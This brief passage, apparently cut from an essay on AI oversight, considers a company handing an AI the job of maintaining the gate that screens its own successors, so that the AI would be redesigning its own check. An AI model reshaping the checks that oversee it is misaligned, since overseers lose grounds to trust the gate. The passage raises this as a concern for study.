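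That could change if people stop maintaining the gate themselves, as Breitner now does with con-leche. If a company gave that job to the AI whose successors the gate screens, the AI would be redesigning its own gate, and the company would need to know whether the reasons for trusting the new gate were good.
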